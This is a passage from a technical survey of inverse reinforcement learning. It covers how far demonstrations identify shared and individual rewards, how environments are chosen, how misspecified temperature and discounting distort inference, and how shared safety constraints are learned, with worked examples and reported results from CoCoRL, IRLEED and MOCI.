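where C depends on the problem. When θ is small, halving it makes the bound four times as large. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that a reward learned from one demonstrator transfers approximately to new environments if all the principal angles between the old environment and the new one are small.

The constant C can be very large. With rewards between −1 and 1, a discount factor of 0.9 and a temperature of 1, it contains a factor of e^20, or about 485 million. The bound covers the worst case, so it is a poor guide to how much data a typical problem needs. In a grid where one demonstrator faced a north wind and the other an east wind, stronger winds increased the angle and made the inferred rewards more accurate. The rewards also transferred better to a south wind and to a grid with rearranged controls.

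All these tests are for environments with finitely many states. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that the ambiguity within one fixed environment is the same when states and actions are continuous, except that the reward also can't be inferred in situations the demonstrator never reaches.

### Choosing which recordings to collect

Since some environments reveal much more than others, later researchers returned to Amin and Singh's idea of choosing them. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) selects new environments based on what the learner has inferred so far, but does not guarantee how many demonstrations this will take. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, provide such a guarantee for rewards that are weighted sums of known features. Their method has two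 phases:

1. Record the demonstrator in each available environment in turn, until the reward estimate is reliable enough to guide the search.
2. For each environment, estimate which changes to the reward would noticeably alter behaviour there. Choose the environment that would reveal the most about aspects of the reward that are still uncertain, record the demonstrator in it, and update the estimate. Repeat this until the budget runs out.

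After the first phase, the worst loss across the available environments shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the number of recordings, regardless of how many environments there are. For an environment outside this set, the bound on the loss has an additional term for aspects of the reward that none of the available environments reveal, and more recordings cannot reduce this term.

Villin and colleagues tested the method on random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. Each learner could choose among 10 environments and received 100 recorded trajectories. The table shows the largest loss over 1,000 new environments, multiplied by 100. In the left column, the 10 environments were all about equally different from one another, and in the right column, some were much more alike than others.

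| Method | Evenly different | Unevenly different |
|---|---|---|
| Active selection from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Two phases | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Environment design | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Inverse reinforcement learning in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behaviour cloning in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

Using several environments made the biggest difference in the left column, and choosing them well mattered more in the right column. With only one environment, learning a reward did worse than copying the demonstrator's actions, contrary to the usual argument that rewards transfer better than policies. Active selection did slightly better without the first phase, although the proof requires that phase.

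In a test with 100 random mazes, active selection from the start needed 20 trajectories to match what visiting the mazes in turn achieved with 100. It often chose mazes where walls blocked every goal. A demonstrator that cannot reach any goal wanders at random, which shows that all the squares it can reach are worth the same.

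## What separates the shared part from the individual parts

When all demonstrators have the same reward, two sufficiently different environments can reveal it up to a constant. Now let the demonstrators want different things as well. Demonstrator i is soft-optimal for r_0 + b_i and has its own transition probabilities P_i, discount factor γ_i and value function v_i. If we know the temperature τ, we can rearrange the formula for every reward that fits one demonstrator:

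τ log π_i(a|s) = r_0(s,a) + b_i(s,a) + γ_i Σ P_i(s′|s,a) v_i(s′) − v_i(s)

A recording of demonstrator i tells us only the left-hand side, and everything on the right except P_i and γ_i is unknown.

### Exchange and shaping

We can change the right-hand side in two ways without affecting the left. The familiar way is to subtract any function c(s,a) from every b_i and add it to r_0. We can prevent this with a rule, such as requiring the b_i to add up to zero, but the data don't imply that rule.

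The other ambiguity is potential shaping. If all demonstrators act in one environment with one discount factor, we can add a shaping term to r_0 and its potential function to every v_i. The two changes cancel for each demonstrator, so we can't remove this ambiguity by recording more people or by making assumptions about the b_i.

Different environments remove the shaping ambiguity when the rewards are identical, but they make it worse when the b_i are unrestricted. Suppose the b_i add up to zero, so that r_0 is the average of the total rewards. Each total reward comes with its own unknown shaping term. In a single environment, the average of these terms is again a shaping term, with n free numbers for n states. In two environments that pass the rank test for identical rewards, the average is no longer limited to shaping terms and has 2n − 1 free numbers. For two people at the two-button machine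 with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, this means three of the four numbers in r_0 are free.

### Individual rewards built from known features

To make progress, we have to restrict the b_i. Suppose b_i = Φw_i, where Φ is a table of d known features for every state and action, and w_i contains demonstrator i's weights. We also require the weights to add up to zero across demonstrators. Write S_i v for the shaping term v(s) − γ_i Σ P_i(s′|s,a) v(s′). Subtracting demonstrator 1's equation from each of the others eliminates r_0:

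[Φw_i − S_i v_i] − [Φw_1 − S_1 v_1] = τ log(π_i/π_1) for i = 2, …, N

w_1 + … + w_N = 0

These equations are linear in N(n + d) unknowns. If their matrix has rank N(n + d) − 1, the policies determine every w_i exactly and r_0 up to a constant. If the rank is lower, some other combination of shared and individual rewards fits equally well. With no features, this is the rank test for identical rewards.

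When all agents act in the same environment with the same discount factor, the rank cannot exceed N(n + d) − n, because the common shaping term always remains undetermined. If the rank reaches this limit, the w_i are still determined exactly. It does so whenever no weighted sum of the features is itself a shaping term. Two agents are then enough to learn how the agents differ, even without learning what they have in common.

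In the two-button machine, the first person presses "hold" 20% of the time in A and 80% in B. The second presses it 25.7% of the time in A and 95.5% in B. We assume they differ only in how much they like holding. Adding the log odds of "hold" in the two states gives 0 for the first person and 2 for the second. Shaping does not change this sum, and a reward of w for holding adds 2w to it. The second person therefore likes holding by 1 more than the first, so the weights are −0.5 for the first person and 0.5 for the second. We still cannot tell whether both like being in B or like certain button presses.

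If the second person had a different discount factor, the rank would be 5, as required, and we could also recover r_0. But the number of equations would then equal the rank, so any two policies would fit, and we couldn't detect whether the two people actually differed in something other than a liking for "hold".

The choice of features can also hide a difference completely. For example, a feature might measure the current distance to home minus the discounted expected distance at the next step. This feature is a shaping term, so a driver with a large weight on it drives exactly like one with a weight of zero, even though the large weight seems to mean that she loves getting closer to home.

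### What different rules select

Without a list of features, most methods use a penalty or some other rule to choose between the possible splits. A problem with one state and three actions is enough to compare them. Eva and Finn walk home every day by the river, the high street or the park. Both get 1 from the river. Eva also gets 1 from the high street, and Finn gets 1 from the park. With τ = 1, they behave as follows:

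| | River | High street | Park |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reward r_0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Eva's total reward | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Eva's choices | 42.2% | 42.2% | 15.5% |
| Finn's total reward | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Finn's choices | 42.2% | 15.5% | 42.2% |

With one state, shaping can only add a constant, so we can recover both total rewards by setting each person's lowest reward to 0. The only remaining question is how to split them. These are the answers of four rules, with the share of days on which somebody who had only the shared reward would walk by the river:

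| Rule | River | High street | Park | Walks by the river |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the total rewards | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 45.2% |
| Lower of the two rewards for each route | 1 | 0 | 0 | 57.6% |
| Smallest absolute b_i | 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 33.3% to 57.6% |
| Smallest absolute b_i, weighted by use | 1 | 1 | 1 | 33.3% |

A squared penalty makes the shared reward r_0 the average of the agents' rewards, because the sum of (r_i − r_0)² is smallest at the mean. Half of Eva's liking for the high street then becomes part of the shared reward, and Finn gets an individual dislike of it.

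An absolute penalty on the individual parts sets the shared reward r_0 for each route to a median of people's rewards. Raising r_0 reduces the distance to everyone whose reward is higher and increases it for everyone whose reward is lower, so the total stops falling when the two groups are equally large. With two people, every value between their rewards gives the same total. With three, a preference that two of them have is counted as shared even if the third does not have it.

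The last row applies to a penalty averaged over the actions people actually take, as in MSRD. Eva uses the high street much more than Finn, so giving Finn a dislike of it adds less to the penalty than giving Eva a liking for it. The same happens with the park. If the total rewards fit exactly, Eva and Finn have no preference in common under this rule.

Taking the lower reward gives the right answer here only because of how we set up the example. Eva and Finn would behave the same way as they do now if they shared no preference, Eva disliked the park and Finn disliked the high street, and then the last row would be correct. The lower reward also depends on the constants we choose. If we add 2 to each of Finn's rewards, they become 3, 2 and 3, and the "shared" reward is the same as Eva's.

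### Different temperatures and discount factors

So far we have assumed that we know how carefully each person chooses. Suppose instead that Eva and Finn have the same rewards of 2, 1 and 0, but Finn's temperature is 2 and Eva's is 1. If we assume both temperatures are 1, Finn's rewards appear to be 1, 0.5 and 0. Averaging his apparent rewards with Eva's gives 1.5, 0.75 and 0, so Eva's individual reward for the river is 0.5 and Finn's is −0.5. Finn then seems to dislike the river, when he only chooses less carefully than Eva.

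A wrong temperature does little harm with a single demonstrator. Skalse and Abate (2022) prove in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the inferred reward still ranks all policies correctly, because the error only changes the reward's scale. But when we average or subtract the rewards of several people, their relative scales matter. In the original example, if Finn's temperature is 0.5 and we assume 1, his rewards appear to be 2, 0 and 2. The average then ranks the park above the high street, although their true shared rewards are equal.

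If agents differ only in temperature, each individual part b_i is a multiple of the shared reward r_0, apart from shaping. This pattern is a reason to suspect temperature differences but doesn't prove them, since an agent who cares less about everything produces the same pattern.

Discount factors cause a similar confusion. The two people at the two-button machine both value being in B at 1.54, but their discount factors are 0.9 and 0.5. If we assume 0.9 for both and a reward that depends only on the state, the second person seems to value B at only 0.86, because we mistake impatience for a weaker preference.

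Wrong discount factors and transition probabilities can distort the inferred reward even with one demonstrator, for the same reason that a reward may not transfer when these change. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate find that a very wide class of behaviour models is not robust to such errors, however small. If γ is slightly wrong, the shaping term no longer cancels exactly, and the remainder can be arbitrarily large because v can be. This is a worst case. In their longer treatment, Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which more accurate behaviour models reduced the error in the inferred reward.

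People may not have a constant discount factor. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives an example in which buying a gym membership has a reward of −1, exercising at the next step has a reward of −16, and the benefit one step later is worth 30. The agent discounts hyperbolically, dividing a reward t steps away by 1 + t. Before buying, the whole plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1. After buying, the rest is worth −16 + 15 = −1. An agent who doesn't foresee this change buys the membership but doesn't exercise. An analyst who assumes ordinary discounting has to conclude that the agent enjoys paying for the membership, and would include this in b_i. Skalse and Abate prove that the behaviour of such agents does not, in general, reveal enough about the reward to find the correct optimal policy.

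### A preference or a mistake

MSRD interprets b_i as a personal style. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev and Pedarsani, 2024) uses the same sum but treats b_i as the demonstrator's error about the true reward. The interpretation affects how a navigation app should help Eva. The app should take her liking for the high street into account if it is a preference, but try to correct it if it is a mistake.

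Beliaev and Pedarsani's method, IRLEED, gives demonstrator i the weights β_i(θ + ε_i), where θ contains the true weights, ε_i is the error and β_i is the precision, or 1/τ. The likelihood depends only on this product, so for any θ and any positive precisions, we can choose errors that fit the data equally well. They acknowledge that the true θ is not the only solution and that the likelihood does not rule out a shared reward of zero. They therefore add a squared penalty on the errors in the version with neural networks.

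The test of the feature-based version used a simulated grid with five demonstrators, 40 trajectories from each, and 121 combinations of precision and accuracy. The resulting policies did 30.3% better on average than those from pooled maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning. In each of two rounds, the training procedure fitted θ until it converged, then updated the errors and precisions. Since the likelihood alone cannot determine θ, this order must have influenced the result. The simulated errors were random with a mean of zero, which suits a method that starts from what the demonstrators have in common.

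Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a much more general negative result. They describe a person by a reward and a planner, which is any rule that turns rewards into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's biases. If we know nothing about the planner, any reward is compatible with any behaviour. Three explanations always work:

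- The person gets a reward for doing exactly what they do, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The person gets a penalty for doing exactly what they do, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.
- The person wants nothing, and would act this way whatever the reward was.

Observing the person in more environments does not necessarily rule out these three explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simpler explanations would not rule them out either, because they are among the simplest. Every explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, and these three contain almost nothing else, whereas a realistic account of someone's goals and biases is longer. Reversing both the reward and the planner also gives an explanation about as simple as the original. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need normative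 assumptions, which we cannot learn from behaviour alone.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, looked for weak but sufficient assumptions. They observe many tasks with different rewards and assume that the demonstrator plans in the same way in all of them. This still allows for a demonstrator who minimises the reversed reward in every task, so they also assume either that the demonstrator is close to optimal or that the rewards of some tasks are known.

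They trained a neural network to imitate the planner and then searched for the rewards that would make it reproduce the behaviour. This worked better than assuming the wrong bias, but the network's inaccuracy as a planner hurt the results far more than learning the bias helped. The method also does not directly solve our problem, because if we modelled several people with one common planner, any difference in their biases would show up as a difference in their inferred rewards.

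A known bias can even help us infer rewards. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person moves away from a hole whichever of two rewards is larger, so we can't infer from her behaviour which one it is. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so we can identify it from her choice.

### Asking the demonstrator

If recordings cannot separate two explanations, we can collect a different kind of data. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) study people who teach a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee across a table. The cup passes a laptop at varying distances, either because the person doesn't mind how close it gets or because they are busy keeping the cup upright. In their model, each feature has its own precision β_j and weight θ_j, but the likelihood again contains only their product, so the recordings cannot distinguish indifference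 (θ_j near 0) from inattention (β_j near 0).

In one approach, a robot looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations and compares the variation with simulations in which the demonstrator did or did not care about them. It then asks for new demonstrations in which people pay attention to the features they may have overlooked. In a study with a real robot, people gave more informative demonstrations after such a request than with no guidance or after only watching the robot. When several people teach one robot, the same kind of request could distinguish a personal preference from a lapse.

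In *Imitating the Imperfect*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) treat every difference between demonstrators as a difference in skill. They assume that each recorded action comes from either a common optimal policy or a common suboptimal one, and that demonstrator i has an unknown probability α_i of supplying an optimal action. The method estimates these probabilities together with a score for each action. Swapping the names "optimal" and "suboptimal" would fit the data equally well, so the method needs at least one expert label to determine which is which. With that help, it worked well in simulated control tasks, even when every α_i was between 0.05 and 0.15.

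The expert label can identify the better behaviour only if one behaviour is actually better. Anna prefers the left lane and Ben the right, but the model could treat this difference in preference as a difference in skill. If the labelled expert drives on the left, the model would then rate Anna as the skilled driver and Ben as the poor one.

### Imperfect demonstrators as constraints

Another approach limits how much return an expert's mistakes can lose, without modelling the mistakes themselves. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) assumes that we observe one optimal expert and several worse ones with the same reward. For each worse expert i, we know a bound ξ_i on how much return it loses compared with the optimal expert. Rewards lie between 0 and 1.

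Every reward that makes the first expert optimal has the form

r(s,a) = −ζ(s,a) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s,a) v(s′),

where ζ(s,a) is how much worse action a is than the expert's choice. It is zero for the expert's own actions and cannot be negative. Poiani and colleagues prove that each additional expert adds one condition: from any starting state, the expected discounted sum of ζ along that expert's path is at most ξ_i.

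If a second expert loses little overall compared with the optimal one, the choices it makes differently cannot be very bad. Suppose it loses at most 0.1 overall and takes a different exit half the time. This exit can then be at most 0.2 worse than the optimal one. Without the second expert, we would know only that this exit is no better. A second expert adds no information if it behaves just like the optimal one or if the bound on its loss is very large.

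The condition limits ζ but not v, so these experts do not reduce the ambiguity from shaping. Using them also requires more data, especially if some of them rarely take the informative actions. And we need to know the bounds in units of a reward we have not yet found. Lap times might provide them for racing drivers, but courtesy has no obvious equivalent.

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) do not assume an optimal expert. Each demonstrator k has a declared bound ε_k on its average loss per step, with later steps discounted. The method keeps only the rewards under which every demonstrator's loss is within its bound. Reward values must be non-negative and sum to 1 over all states and actions, which fixes their scale.

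The method assumes a common reward but can also accommodate individual preferences. Let W be the difference between the highest and lowest values of b_i. An optimal demonstrator gives up shared reward, relative to the best policy for r_0, only if it gains at least as much from b_i, and it can gain at most W per step. Its loss per step under r_0 is therefore at most W, or W + τ log k for a soft-optimal demonstrator with k actions. If we know that individual preferences are small, we can constrain the shared reward without deciding how to split each agent's reward into shared and individual parts.

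Combining the constraints from Eva and Finn rules out shared rewards that one person's walks alone would allow. Under their true shared reward, each loses 1 − 0.422 = 0.578 per walk, so we set the bound at 0.58. Eva's walks alone would allow a shared reward that favours only the high street. Finn's walks rule it out, because he uses the high street on 15.5% of days and would lose 0.845 under that reward. Eva's walks rule out a reward that favours only the park. A reward for the river satisfies both bounds, but so does an equal reward for all three routes.

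To avoid such uninformative answers, Kim and colleagues choose the reward that most favours the demonstrators' average behaviour over a poor baseline policy. With random walking as the baseline, this rule selects the river. It would also select the river if Eva and Finn shared no preference and merely disliked different routes, so here too the choice between the two explanations comes from the rule.

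Kim and colleagues prove that a new demonstrator never enlarges the set of rewards, and that it certainly shrinks it if it visits enough new situations with a small enough loss. If it spends 10% of its time on new state-action pairs and the others have covered 50, a bound below 0.1/50 = 0.002 is sufficient. They also give two conditions under which the remaining rewards are close to making the truly optimal policy optimal:

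- Some mixture of the demonstrators visits nearly the same states and actions as the optimal policy, and their bounds are small.
- For every seriously wrong reward, some demonstrator would break its bound. This does not require anyone to be nearly optimal, but the relevant bounds have to be tight.

The first test of the second condition used a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals that offered shortcuts. Each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal and ignored the rest. The table shows how suboptimal the truly best policy appeared under the learned reward, averaged over 20 random maps. In a second test, the demonstrators improved, and the last one knew all 20 portals.

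| Demonstrators | Constraints | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 1, knowing one portal | 0.389 | 0.564 |
| 20, each knowing a different portal | 0.043 | 0.550 |
| 1, in the test with improving demonstrators | 0.428 | 0.594 |
| 20, the last knowing every portal | 0.002 | 0.330 |

In the first test, 19 of the 20 demonstrators walk past any given portal. A method that fits everyone's behaviour together treats using the portal as unusual and learns a low value for it. The constraints require a reward to be compatible with each person's limited losses, so the majority's behaviour does not override the evidence from the one person who knows the shortcut. However, the maximum entropy method assumed the same precision for everyone and might have done better with individual estimates.

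Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained a small language model on arithmetic problems with five tools, where each demonstrator could use only one. The learned scores ranked a correct answer above a nearly correct one 63.7% of the time with one demonstrator and 75.2% with five. Maximum entropy averaged 32.3%, worse than chance.

The separation depends on the declared bounds. Bounds that are too tight exclude the true reward, and bounds that are too loose exclude very little. When the right bounds are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while checking performance on separate data.

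### Deciding without choosing a split

Picking one reward from the set may be unnecessary. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) proposes choosing the option with the smallest worst-case loss across the rewards that remain possible. The size of that loss shows whether the data are sufficient for the intended use.

Suppose we accept any shared reward for Eva and Finn that lies between their total rewards for every route. The river is then worth 1, and each other route is worth between 0 and 1. An app that has to recommend one route can safely choose the river, since no possible shared reward makes another route better. But a planner who wants to know how often someone with only the shared reward would walk by the river can only narrow the answer to between 33.3% and 57.6%. The estimate with the smallest worst-case error is 45.5%,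 which could be off by up to 12 percentage points. More recordings of Eva and Finn would not reduce this error.

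## 2023 to 2026: When what is shared is a constraint

The methods so far treat what demonstrators share as a reward, which each of them can trade off against individual wishes. Traffic rules often act as constraints instead. A courier gains much more from a saved minute than a tourist does, but both may drive exactly at the speed limit. The limit they share stays the same however much each would gain by breaking it.

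### Limits and prices

A constrained decision process adds costs to the usual rewards. Each action has a cost c(s,a), such as 1 for a step above the speed limit and 0 for any other. Write J(π) for the expected discounted sum of costs under policy π. Demonstrator i looks for the policy with the highest return under its own reward r_i among those that satisfy

J(π) ≤ ξ

where the threshold ξ is the same for everyone. There can be several such constraints, each with its own cost and threshold. A threshold of zero makes the constraint hard, so that any action with a cost is forbidden. A positive threshold makes it soft, so that some speeding is acceptable if the total stays small enough.

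Most methods for learning constraints assume that the analyst knows the rewards. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) explains that it is otherwise hard to tell whether someone is obeying a constraint, maximising a reward or doing both. With known rewards, the inference is simple. In *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) look for trajectories that would have earned the demonstrator more reward than the recorded one. These must break a constraint, or the demonstrator would have chosen them.

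If the rewards are unknown, it is tempting to treat the constraint as a penalty and put it into r_0. Suppose two drivers each choose a level of risk between 0 and 1. The first values speed at 1 per unit of risk and the second at 3, and both stop at 0.5 because that is the limit. Here is what they would do if there were no limit, only a common penalty:

| Penalty per unit of risk | First driver's best risk | Second driver's best risk |
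|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | any level | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | any level |

No single penalty explains both drivers. A penalty of 1 explains the first, because it makes every level of risk, including 0.5, equally good for that driver, but the second would then take all the risk available. If the penalty is 3, it explains the second driver, but the first would take no risk.

In *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove that this can happen even if the analyst knows every demonstrator's reward. In their example, there are two actions and nobody may choose either more than half the time, so everyone has to pick at random, whatever they prefer. A common penalty could make one person indifferent between the actions, but not two people with different preferences.

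*A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) explains that a constraint can be replaced with a penalty. Demonstrator i then maximises r_i − λ_i c, but the right weight λ_i depends on r_i. It is 1 for the first driver, 3 for the second, and 0 for someone who would stay below the limit anyway. The drivers therefore share the cost function and the threshold but not the weight. Their behaviour also differs under the same penalty if their choices are random. If each driver makes a soft choice between speeding and not speeding at temperature 1, a penalty of 1 makes the first speed half the time and the second 88% of the time.

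If the individual rewards are unknown too, a sum r_0 + b_i can fit both drivers, but it would mislead us into concluding that they care equally about speed. Since neither driver goes to an extreme, each driver's total reward must be the same at every level of risk. Both drivers therefore get the same b_i, which exactly cancels whatever penalty we put into r_0.

### The convex hull of safe behaviour

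Lindner and colleagues' method, CoCoRL, does not estimate the demonstrators' rewards. It assumes that all demonstrators respect the constraints, and that each cost is a weighted sum of known features with unknown weights. It has three steps:

1. For each demonstrator, compute the feature expectations **f**(π_i), the expected discounted total of each feature.
2. Form the convex hull of these points, which contains all their weighted averages.
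3. Rewrite the hull as a list of linear limits on the features, and find the best policy for a new reward within those limits.

Every policy in the hull is safe because its expected cost is a weighted average of the demonstrators' costs. If none of those costs exceeds the threshold, their average cannot either. The analyst does not need to know the cost weights, the thresholds or even the number of constraints, and the demonstrators do not have to perform their tasks well. When the analyst estimates the feature expectations from recordings, the guarantee becomes approximate, and halving the permitted error takes four times as many recordings.

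Suppose drivers may speed at most 50% of the time and follow other cars too closely at most 40% of the time. One driver likes only speeding and ends up at (0.5, 0), another likes only close following and ends up at (0, 0.4), and a third does neither and stays at (0, 0). The convex hull of these points is a triangle. A new driver who values both habits at 1 can get at most 0.5 inside the triangle, while the true limits allow (0.5, 0.4), which is worth 0.9, so the regret is 0.4. Once the data include a driver who likes both habits, the hull becomes the full rectangle and the regret disappears.

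If rewards are also weighted sums of the features, some corner of the true safe set is always optimal. Lindner and colleagues assume that new drivers' rewards come from the same distribution as the demonstrators', so the data eventually include the corners that matter. With four corners, their bound guarantees a 90% chance of zero regret after 146 optimal demonstrators. If the four kinds of driver are equally common, nine demonstrators are enough. Lindner and colleagues also extend the result to noisy demonstrators, but the corresponding formula requires about 1.8 billion of them with two features, a discount factor of 0.9 and a precision of 1.

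Without further assumptions, no larger set is certain to be safe, because for any policy outside the hull, there are constraints that would forbid it and rewards under which all the demonstrators would still be optimal. With only the two drivers who both take a risk of 0.5, the hull is a single point, so CoCoRL would forbid even driving more carefully, because the data don't rule out that 0.5 is the minimum allowed risk as well as the maximum. Adding a driver who takes no risk extends the hull to everything between 0 and 0.5.

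If we assume that demonstrators are optimal and not indifferent, we can also identify some policies that are certainly unsafe. A driver who accepts a risk of 0.5 when 0 was possible must like risk and would have taken more if the rules allowed it, so any higher risk must be unsafe. We may still be unable to classify some policies as safe or unsafe, and Lindner and colleagues suggest using these to choose what to learn about next.

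The hull does not exclude demonstrators who break the rules, so a single driver with a risk of 0.9 would extend it to 0.9. Lindner and colleagues name the assumption that demonstrators are safe as a main limitation, and it is a serious one for recordings of real traffic.

### Grids and a junction

Lindner and colleagues tested CoCoRL on random 10 × 10 grids with 20 goals, four constraints and 10 cells that agents could visit only to a limited extent. They compared it with three baselines that use maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning:

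- The first fits a separate reward to each demonstrator and uses the average as the shared part.
- The second fits a shared part and an individual part for each demonstrator, as in r_0 + b_i.
- The third knows the individual rewards and fits only the shared part.

Across 100 random seeds, CoCoRL's policies were always safe and approached the best safe return as the number of demonstrators grew. This remained true when the researchers moved the goals or made the agent's movements more reliable after training. None of the baselines learned reliably safe policies. On the unchanged grids, the second baseline was unsafe with few demonstrators and safe but suboptimal with many.

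That baseline is a weak test of additive rewards. It starts both parts at zero, and each update adds the same correction to both, scaled by a different learning rate for each. The shared part is therefore always proportional to the sum of the individual parts, and the learning rates determine the split. MSRD, by contrast, regularises the individual part. The baseline with known rewards is better evidence against penalties, because it only has to learn the shared part. It earned high returns but broke the constraints.

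The second test used a simulated road junction. Drivers wanted to turn left, turn right or go straight, and had different preferences about speed and heading. The constraints limited speeding to 20% of steps, driving too close to another car to 20%, leaving the road to 10% and collisions to 5%. With about 200 demonstrations, CoCoRL found policies with high returns, and its policies stayed safe when the task changed or traffic was more aggressive. Sometimes the optimiser found no policy within the hull, and the car stood still before the junction, which was safe but earned no reward.

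Inverse reinforcement learning also achieved decent returns here, and its cars usually avoided crashes, which also lower the return. But they did not keep to the limits on speed and distance, where the rules conflict with what drivers want. Violations became much more frequent when Lindner and colleagues added the learned penalty to a new reward. They suspect that the penalty was no longer the right size, as we would expect from the two drivers needing penalties of different sizes.

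In the test with a new task, the demonstrators only turned left or right, and the new driver wanted to go straight. CoCoRL allowed this because the researchers built the hull from only the four features that count undesirable events. Another available feature recorded whether a car went straight, and it was zero for every demonstrator. Including this feature in the hull would have ruled out going straight. The analyst therefore needs to know in advance which features the constraints could involve.

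### Several tasks with known rewards

Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, object that CoCoRL can only recombine behaviour it has already seen, and may do very badly on a new task. Their alternative requires more knowledge. The analyst knows the reward r_i of each task and supplies a class of possible cost functions. The method alternates between two steps:

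1. For each task, train a policy that maximises the known reward within the current constraint.
2. Update the cost function so that it assigns high costs to what these policies do and low costs to what the demonstrators do.

Each task has its own weight λ_i, but all tasks share the cost function c. The method can therefore explain the two drivers' behavior with weights of 1 and 3, and the proof that a common penalty may not exist does not apply to it.

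With a single task, it is hard to tell whether a behaviour was avoided because it was forbidden or because it was not useful. Kim, Swamy and colleagues showed this with a simulated four-legged robot that had ten tasks, each with a different route across a maze whose walls it could walk through for a penalty. From one task, their method inferred false walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Learning a constraint from each task separately and then combining the ten also failed. When the method learned one constraint from all ten tasks together, it approximately recovered the maze, and its policies performed as well as the demonstrators and broke the constraint no more often than they did.

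Recovering a cost function exactly is much harder. Kim, Swamy and colleagues prove that it is possible with as many suitably different optimal demonstrators as there are state-action pairs, if the constraint holds all of them back. That is four people for the two-button machine and 500 for a 10 × 10 grid with five actions. They consider exact recovery too ambitious and instead prove that, after enough random tasks, the learned constraint leads to policies on new tasks of the same kind that are, on average, about as safe and successful as the demonstrators. CoCoRL's guarantee is stronger in one respect, because it covers every policy in the hull and not just an average over tasks.

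Later work has used this multi-task method to learn safety functions for controllers, for example *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025). But a learned constraint may not transfer to a different vehicle. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) identifies the learned constraint with the set of states from which the agent can no longer avoid a violation. A car can safely get closer to a wall than a lorry with weaker brakes moving at the same speed, so a constraint learned from cars could be too lax for lorries.

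### Clusters with common forbidden states

Multi-Objective Constraint Inference (MOCI) learns the constraints and the individual rewards together. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), who present it in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, assume that there are K types of demonstrator, and that nobody has labelled the recordings. Type k has its own weights w_k on known features, and all types avoid the same set C of forbidden states. A path that avoids C has probability

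P(path | C, w_k) = exp( w_k · φ(path) ) / Z(C, w_k)

where φ(path) is the path's feature total and Z sums the same exponential over all permitted paths. Any other path has probability zero. Training repeats three steps:

1. Estimate the probability that each path came from each type, as in ordinary clustering by expectation-maximisation.
2. Update each type's weights and its share of the data.
3. Among the states that nobody visited, forbid the one that raises the likelihood of the data the most. Continue until the gain falls below a threshold.

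Forbidding an unvisited state never makes the recorded paths less likely, because it only removes alternatives to them. Only the threshold stops the method from forbidding every unvisited state. With one type of demonstrator, forbidding a state that the model expects on a fraction p of trips raises the average log-likelihood by −log(1 − p). With a threshold of 0.05, the method therefore forbids any unvisited state that the model expects on more than about 5% of trips. But there is a 36% chance that 20 trips will all miss a permitted state that demonstrators cross on 5% of trips.

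Shah, Lisowska and colleagues tested MOCI on small grids with grass, rocks and impassable water. One type of expert liked grass and the other liked rocks, and each type supplied 10 paths. MOCI found the water cells and each type's favourite terrain, but it also labelled some harmless, unvisited cells as forbidden. On a 5 × 5 grid, its mean squared error for the constraints was 0.027, compared with 0.25 and 0.36 for two older methods that assume a single type of expert. If each cell counts as either forbidden or permitted, these errors correspond to about 0.7, 6 and 9 wrong cells out of 25.

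Separating the two types contributed little to this result. Across 50 data sets, MOCI's average error was 0.027 with one type and 0.023 with two. The F1 score, which combines the share of inferred bans that are real with the share of real bans that the method finds, was 0.891 with one type and 0.907 with two. Both differences are small compared with the variation between data sets. MOCI's large advantage over the older methods must come from something else, perhaps from learning reward weights at all. Both types also had negative true weights for water, so the test does not show whether MOCI can distinguish a ban from a dislike that everyone shares.

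The analyst has to choose K, and the method cannot represent soft constraints such as the two drivers' risk limit. It also treats every visited state as permitted, so if even one demonstrator enters a forbidden state, the method infers that the state is allowed. If different groups obey different rules, a single set C is wrong. Liu and colleagues describe a 2023 method by Qiao and colleagues that sorts demonstrators into groups and learns a constraint for each, but that method needs known rewards.

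### When a penalty is enough

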